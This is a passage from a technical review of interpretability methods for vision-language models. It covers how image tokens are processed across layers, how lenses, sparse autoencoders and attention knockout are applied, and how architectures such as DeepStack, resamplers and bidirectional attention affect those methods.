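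The same delay could be especially harmful for factual questions because, according to *Too Late to Recall*, a model must recognise what an image shows before it can recall facts about it. When Basu and colleagues tested text versions of such questions, LLaVA's language model relied most on layers 4 to 7. If LLaVA recognised a building only at layer 15, those layers would already have run.

This could be consistent with the Mid-Layer Leap, even though image tokens there resemble middle-layer text from the start. LatentLens draws on captions that mostly describe ordinary things, such as a tall building with many windows. An image token could therefore match "building" at layer 0, while the information that identifies it as the Space Needle becomes usable only many layers later. Researchers could test this with a collection of sentences about named landmarks and people, by checking at which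 layer the name appears among the nearest neighbours.

Basu and colleagues' results for images complicate this account. The largest effects came even earlier, in layers 1 to 4, although their experiment can't show when the model recognised the building. Back-patching could be a better test. If late recognition is the problem, copying late image tokens to a point before layer 4 should let the model recall facts from pictures that it could previously recall only from text. Nikankin and colleagues included factual questions among their five tasks, but an average over all five doesn't show how much performance on those questions improved.

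### Early image tokens also work in late layers

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) question how much the later layers contribute. They found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters settle into a stable pattern after a few layers, while text tokens keep changing.

One of their measures is the entropy of the set of image tokens at a layer. It depends on how the tokens' total squared length is divided among perpendicular directions. If those shares are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the entropy is

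$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

A low value means that a few directions account for most of the length. The other two measures are an estimate of how many dimensions the tokens vary in and how sharply each token's path turns from one layer to the next. All three levelled off early for image tokens.

Image tokens can keep becoming more text-like while entropy stays stable. For example, the image tokens (3, 0) and (0, 1) give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. If a layer rotates both by 90 degrees, they become (0, 3) and (−1, 0), and the entropy doesn't change. But both tokens now point in different directions, so a lens or a dictionary might give completely different results. Rotation also leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. The third measure would detect a change in the direction of the tokens' movement, but it can remain constant while they keep moving.

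Their substitution experiment is more relevant. They combined image tokens from an early layer with text tokens from a later one and let the model continue from there. The captions' similarity in meaning to the originals stayed close to 1.0 however far apart the two layers were. Answers to visual questions also changed little. When they used early text tokens instead, the output got steadily worse as the distance between layers grew.

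This is the reverse of back-patching, and the two results conflict less than they appear to. By the later layer, the text tokens have already taken information from image tokens that were processed normally. If image tokens from layer 2 replace those at layer 25 of 32, for example, the change can affect only the last seven layers, and by then the text tokens may not need much more from the image. Substitutions around the middle layers are the most informative, because the text tokens still have much information to take from the image.

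The measures of success also differ. Ghosh and colleagues compared each output with the model's original output, so a wrong answer that stayed wrong counted as preserved. Nikankin and colleagues counted correct answers on tasks where the models did worse with images than with text. Image tokens from early layers may be enough to reproduce a model's original output, while those from late layers, inserted at an earlier layer, improve its accuracy.

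Ghosh and colleagues also removed all image tokens after a chosen layer. Single-token answers remained fairly good, but captions became much worse and approached normal quality only when the image tokens were kept until late in the network. Captions are affected more because the model has to draw on the image again for each new word, and after the removal it can do so only in the earlier layers. When image tokens were removed early, models were less accurate if they wrote out their reasoning first than if they answered directly.

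Fine-tuning the shortened models to imitate the originals restored most of their caption quality, but much less of their accuracy on chart questions. Earlier layers can therefore learn to do some of the later layers' processing of image tokens, at least for general descriptions.

These removal results fit Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 still takes object information from image tokens in layers 15 to 24. The model can use image tokens in late layers without needing to change them further. To find out how much the changes matter, a researcher could run both kinds of substitution on the same model and questions, and count how many answers each corrects and how many it makes wrong.

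## Do the methods carry over to larger and differently built models?

Most of the evidence comes from models whose language model has at most eight billion parameters, uses a causal mask and usually receives one image token per patch. Many current models are larger, and many process images differently. The tools still work on a larger model with the same design and only need more compute. A different design can remove something a tool depends on, such as a fixed place in the picture for each image token.

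### LatentLens on six publicly available models

Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens on six models that other groups had trained. LatentLens labels an image token using its nearest stored text states. The table gives the share of image tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers. For the last four models, the researchers report a range for each pair.

| Model | Language model | Interpretable image tokens (%) |
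|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | Qwen2-7B | 86 |
| Molmo-72B | Qwen2-72B | 78 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 55–62 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B | 55–62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Yi-34B | 33–35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B | 33–35 |

LatentLens had the highest average on all six. The logit lens and the embedding lens typically reached 11 to 35 percent, though the embedding lens reached 70 percent on Molmo-72B. The last two rows contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that most image tokens are interpretable in all the models and at all layers. A score of about a third may not be far above chance, since GPT-5 accepted about 38 percent in the model trained on the top-or-bottom task, where the nearest words were generic.

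Size alone can't explain the spread in scores, because the largest model has the second-highest score. LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B score far below the smaller models from the same developers, but they also differ from those models in training data and language model. Krojer and colleagues leave open why the larger models show less consistent trends across layers.

One possible reason is that, for their own models, they stored no text states between layer 24 and the last two layers. In a 64-layer model such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the same choice would leave out everything between layers 24 and 62, including the middle of the network. But the gap would be even wider in Molmo-72B, which has 80 layers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

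Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to its "OLMo backbone", which they had also used in their own experiments. This appears to be a mistake, because Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B use Qwen2 language models. A different version, Molmo-7B-O, uses OLMo.

Molmo-7B-D and Qwen2-VL-7B started from the same language model, yet their scores differ by at least 24 points, so the difference must come from the training, the vision encoder or the way the models prepare images. The embedding lens made fewer than 20 percent of image tokens interpretable in the frozen Qwen2 models but 70 percent in Molmo-72B, which suggests that its poor result on the frozen models was not a fixed property of the Qwen2 family.

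Training is a plausible cause. Molmo's developers trained it on PixMo-Cap, a dataset of long, detailed captions. Krojer and colleagues trained their own models on the same dataset and took test images from its validation set. A researcher could separate the effects of size and training by training projectors for several sizes of one language model on the same captions.

### Attention knockout in a model with 76 billion parameters

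Kaduri and colleagues used attention knockout on InternVL2-76B, which has the same basic design as LLaVA, and also ran their experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the larger model to describe 80 COCO photographs and stopped either the request or the generated description from attending to the image tokens.

A language model then compared the objects in the new description with those in the original one. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original) and recall (the share of original objects that remain):

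$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In one example, the new description kept three objects, left out six and added three, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.4.

When the description couldn't attend to the image tokens but the request could, the average F1 was also 0.4. The token positions of a generic request such as "describe the image" must therefore have passed on some information about the picture. When only the request couldn't attend to the image tokens, F1 fell to zero, even though the description could still attend to all of them.

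Kaduri and colleagues take the zero as evidence that the request holds an essential summary of the picture. It could also mean the knockout disrupted the model. The request makes up less than 5 percent of the tokens but receives over 60 percent of the attention from the description, so abnormal hidden states there could ruin the output whatever they contain. A researcher could test this by copying the request's hidden states from a run with a different photograph into this one. If the description then mentioned objects from that photograph, the summary explanation would be much stronger.

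In Kaduri and colleagues' 80-layer model, blocking attention to the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed F1. Allowing it only in a middle quarter of the layers also did little harm. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Neo and colleagues found that blocking object tokens had the largest effect in layers 15 to 24 of 32, which is later relative to the model's depth. The tasks differ, since Neo and colleagues asked about specific objects and Kaduri and colleagues ignored attributes when they compared descriptions. Still, scaling up the important layers in a small model doesn't reliably predict those in a large one.

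### When one image token covers several patches

In LLaVA-1.5, each image token starts from one patch. Many newer models combine patches to keep the sequence short. Qwen3-VL merges 2 × 2 blocks with an MLP, as Qwen2-VL does, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them in groups of 16, which gives 256 image tokens. These then go through a linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

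Because averaging and a linear projection can be done in either order, a Gemma 3 image token is, apart from any rescaling, the average of what its 16 patches would have produced separately:

$$p = W\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} v_j\Big) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} W v_j$$

A researcher can therefore decode both the 16 parts and the average, although the language model receives only the average. Qwen3-VL's image tokens can't be split this way because the MLP is not linear.

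Averaging patches can keep a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from detecting small objects. Suppose a model averages 16 patches, and the only patch on a cat would activate the SAE's cat feature with a strength of 6. If the other 15 patches contribute nothing, the average has a strength of 0.375. If the feature's threshold is 2, the SAE sets this to zero. A lens may also miss the cat, because words for the other 15 patches may rank higher.

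Gemma 4 lets the number of image tokens vary, with a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 per image (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) resized every picture to 960 × 672 pixels, which gave a grid of 14 × 20 image tokens, each covering 48 × 48 pixels. With a limit of 70, each token would cover about four times that area. The percentage of "interpretable image tokens" could change with this setting alone, because a larger region contains more things for a judge to match.

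### Resamplers and tiled images

A resampler, such as the Q-Former or the Perceiver resampler, goes further than merging neighbouring patches because it combines information from the whole image. It has a fixed set of learned query vectors, each of which attends to all the patches and produces one output vector. That vector may combine a dog on the left with a lamp on the right, so it has no single matching patch for a judge to inspect or a heat map to mark. Researchers also can't remove an object by replacing the tokens that cover it.

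Krojer and colleagues did not test LatentLens on such models, but Jiang and colleagues could still detect and remove hallucinated objects in InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former does not preserve the image's spatial grid. It can therefore be possible to tell whether an object is present without that grid, though it is much harder to tell where the object is.

Some current Q-Formers arrange their outputs in a grid. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes four "spatial Q-Former entries" in Granite Vision 4.1-4B that produce outputs on a 12 × 12 grid. Each output then has an assigned position, but a researcher would still have to check that it mainly describes that part of the picture.

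Tiling has the opposite effect, because several sets of image tokens cover the same place. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) describes a model that encodes the whole page as 256 tokens and can add up to six enlarged crops of 144 tokens each, for a maximum of 1,120. If a researcher replaces the tokens for a word in one crop, the model may still read the word from the whole-page tokens, so an ablation has to include every set of tokens that covers the word.

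Extra image tokens also make some measures easier to pass. In Fan and colleagues' search for labelled objects, a label has 2,880 chances to appear in LLaVA-1.5 but would have 5,600 in a model with 1,120 image tokens. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reports an even larger budget of about 3,000 tokens for a static image. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same number of candidate words.

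### Attention in both directions

Gemma 3 lets every patch of an image attend to every other inside the language model, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). For a prompt with one image, the mask becomes

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i, \text{ or if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are both image positions} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, lenses, probes and SAEs can be applied as before, and a question after the image still can't change the image tokens. But position has to be interpreted differently. Every patch can attend to the same number of patches, so that number can't explain a difference between two patches of blue sky. The last row no longer has access to more of the image than other rows do, which makes it a less obvious place to look for a summary. Tracing a route with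 attention knockout is also harder, because information can pass from a late patch to an early one and back again in the next layer.

T5Gemma 2 changes the architecture as well as the attention mask. Its encoder processes the prompt with attention in both directions, and its decoder writes the answer. If the encoder's input includes both the image tokens and the question, the image tokens can depend on the question wherever it appears in the prompt. Researchers then can't compute the image tokens once and reuse them for every question, as they can with LLaVA-1.5.

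The only image states that T5Gemma 2's decoder uses are the encoder's final ones, whereas the image states after LLaVA-1.5's last layer have no effect on the answer. Every decoder layer in T5Gemma 2 computes its own keys and values from these encoder states. The logit lens is poorly suited to T5Gemma 2 because the model never multiplies an encoder state by the unembedding matrix. LatentLens could still work if the researcher stored text states from the encoder instead of the decoder.

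In other models, the language model has no image tokens. Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision instead add cross-attention layers that pass information from the vision encoder's output to the text positions. There are therefore no hidden states at image positions to analyze with a lens or SAE. Researchers can study the encoder's features, the text positions or the cross-attention between them, but the results can't be compared directly with those from LLaVA's image tokens.

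### When image features enter after the first layer

DeepStack is a design in which image features enter the language model at several depths. Qwen3-VL uses a version of it. One set of features enters at the input, as in LLaVA. Three more sets, from intermediate layers of the vision encoder, are added to the outputs of the first three layers of the language model. For those layers, the update from the first section gains a term:

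$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l + v_i^l$$

Here $v_i^l$ is the added image feature. Suppose an image token is (4, 0) at the input, the first layer's sublayers add nothing, and the injected feature is (0, 3). The token becomes (4, 3), and its cosine similarity to the input falls to 0.8. On a graph of change by depth, the language model would seem to have transformed the token, although the new part came straight from the encoder. A word that appears at layer 3 might likewise have come from the injection.

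Du and colleagues tested which of these entries the answers depend on. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, then used the original photograph for some entries and the recoloured object's features for others. They then asked what colour that object and a second, unchanged object were. The table gives the increase in "blue" answers about the edited object minus the increase for the unchanged one. A value of 1 would mean the edit changed every answer about the edited object and none about the unchanged one.

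| Model | Blue only at the input | Blue only at later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the original DeepStack model. Its later entries carry a view with twice the resolution in each direction, while Qwen3-VL's carry less-processed features of the same view. This difference could explain the reversal, but the models also differ in their language models and training.

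A lens applied at layer 0 therefore reads the features that determine these answers in Qwen3-VL, but in the original DeepStack it reads features that hardly affect them. Neo and colleagues' ablation would have the same problem, because replacing the image tokens before the first layer leaves intact the image features that enter at later layers.

The later entries do affect Qwen3-VL's answers. On synthetic images, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B later features with the wrong stripe orientation. This changed 20 percent of the answers when the image at the input was sharp and 81 percent when it was slightly blurred. Without the conflicting features, the model answered every question correctly even with the blur, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that blur increases the later features' influence.

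The same experiments show how much two sizes of one model can differ. A strong blur at all entries lowered the accuracy of both Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B on stripe orientation by 50 points. When the researchers restored the sharp features at the later entries only, the 32B model regained 48 points and the 8B model regained 8, so studying only the 8B model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the 32B model. This difference was specific to the stripe task, and both models recovered little when they had to read short text or documents.

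Researchers can adapt lenses to this design by recording each injected feature and subtracting it before reading the hidden state, or by running the model with and without the injection and comparing the readings. Subtraction is exact only at the layer of the injection, because the added feature changes what later layers compute. From layer 4 onwards, comparing the two runs is better.

### Discrete image tokens and joint training

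Some models turn an image into entries from a fixed list of discrete visual codes. Chameleon, which Wu and colleagues studied, uses such codes for both understanding and generating images. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* uses a continuous encoder for understanding images and discrete codes, on a 27 × 27 grid, for generating them.

Unlike LLaVA's image tokens, a discrete image token has a known index at the input and, if the model generates images, a known next code to predict. The embedding lens at layer 0 would return the token's own code, with a cosine similarity of 1, because the token is a row of the embedding matrix. The logit lens may return the next visual code. These codes aren't words, so a researcher has to exclude them from the candidates to test whether the hidden state resembles language. In HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, this problem applies to generated images, because images given to the model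 for understanding enter as continuous vectors.

Models trained on images and text together from the start, such as Chameleon, have no earlier text-only version to freeze or compare with. A feature for dogs could have formed from sentences, photographs or both, and researchers can't tell which. An SAE trained only on text hidden states would still show whether images and text share features in the finished model, but it couldn't show that the features came from language.

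### Claude 3 Sonnet's features and pictures

The best-known claim that text-trained features also respond to images concerns Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on hidden states from a middle layer of the model, using only text. Some of the features also responded to matching pictures. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it.

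This is good evidence that individual features can respond to both text and images in a model much more capable than LLaVA-1.5. It doesn't show how well the dictionary represents image tokens in general. The researchers presented examples for selected features, but did not report the reconstruction error at image positions, the number of features active there, or how often the strongest labels fitted a random picture. A dictionary could contain a feature that reliably detects the bridge and still miss most of the information in each image token.

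The finding is also compatible with the results for Gemma 2 and Llama, because even a low matching rate allows some good matches. Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from images before the researchers trained the SAEs, so its shared features may come from learning from images.

### Are the newer dictionaries made for images?

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, includes SAEs for every layer of the models with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The three largest models accept images, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) state in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* that they trained the SAEs on hidden states from text. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training on chat data, with prompts from two public collections and responses from Gemma.

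The Gemma 3 models are useful for finding out why Gemma 2 and Llama gave different results. With Gemma Scope 2, a researcher could run the same test on models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries would all come from one group, and the developer trained the models' image processing. The researcher would still have to correct for the vector length of the image tokens, as with the original Gemma Scope. Pooling 16 patches into each image token could also weaken features for small objects.

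Qwen-Scope provides 14 sets of SAEs for seven language models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Alibaba Cloud says the SAEs were trained on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data, but it is unclear from this description whether any were image tokens. Qwen3-VL uses Qwen3 language models, so some of these SAEs may be close enough to try on it. However, multimodal training has changed the language model, and the DeepStack features would affect the first three layers. The first thing to check would be how well the SAEs reconstruct Qwen3-VL's activations on text.

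Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs directly on image tokens from layer 26 of 35 in Gemma 4 E2B, giving the model images without any text prompt. The training set had 50,000 images with 280 image tokens each, or 14 million hidden states. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, with 64 active at a time.

Across six types of SAE, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ranged from 0.145 to 0.217. A standard SAE that keeps the 64 strongest features had an FVU of 0.192. The researchers first subtracted the average hidden state and normalised the lengths, so that neither a shared offset nor a few very long vectors could make the FVU misleadingly low. The Llama Scope dictionaries that Naghashyar and colleagues adapted to LLaVA-MORE had a much lower FVU on image tokens, 0.037 with 50 active features. But those dictionaries were larger, and Naghashyar and colleagues described no such normalisation,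 so the gap doesn't show that Gemma 4's image tokens are harder to represent.

The Gemma 4 experiment tested whether SAE features form hierarchies, such as a general feature for birds and more specific features for chickens and roosters. Gemma 4 generally showed the same patterns as CLIP and DINOv2. General and specific features could be grouped sensibly, but they often were not active together. The dictionaries cover no text positions, so they can't show whether Gemma 4 represents a bird in a photograph and the word "bird" in the same way.

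### Reading the vision encoder instead

An SAE inside the vision encoder avoids most of the problems with connectors because it comes before pooling, resampling or injection. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues trained such SAEs on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To label a feature, they gave the model a white image, added the feature's direction at every position in one encoder layer and asked the language model what the image showed.

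Each label's score is how often pictures generated from it activated the feature more than random photographs did, with 0.5 being chance. For the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, labels from steering scored 0.68, while labels from the pictures that activated the feature most scored 0.72 to 0.79, depending on how the active regions were marked. Combining the two methods gave 0.79 to 0.84. Labels from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

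Steering also avoided errors caused by objects that often appear together. For example, a feature for branches may be most active in photographs of birds, so a model that sees only those photographs may label it "bird". Among the 300 features on which the two methods disagreed most, the researchers found such errors in the labels based on top pictures but none in those from steering. These errors are probably less common across all features, where the methods disagree less.

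These labels describe what the encoder can pass on and what the language model outputs when a feature is strong. They don't show what an ordinary image token holds after pooling and several layers of processing. A label also depends on whether the language model can name the feature, which may be why larger models gave better results.

### What outsiders can't test on closed models

All the tools in this field need access to a model's weights or hidden states. Users of a closed model can send it pictures, read its answers and sometimes get the probabilities of the output words. They can test whether an answer depends on part of a picture by recolouring an object there or adding noise to it. But they can't apply a lens to an image token, replace it with an average one or measure how well a dictionary rebuilds it.

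Researchers often can't tell whether a model has image tokens in LLaVA's sense, because developers may not disclose how the image enters the language model and researchers can't infer this from correct answers. Du and colleagues make a similar point about DeepStack models, where all entry points normally receive the same image, so one can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

Studying an open model as a substitute for a closed one is risky for the same reason. Qwen3-VL-8B and the original DeepStack model both receive image features at several depths, and a researcher who knew only that a closed model did too could not have predicted which of the two it would resemble.
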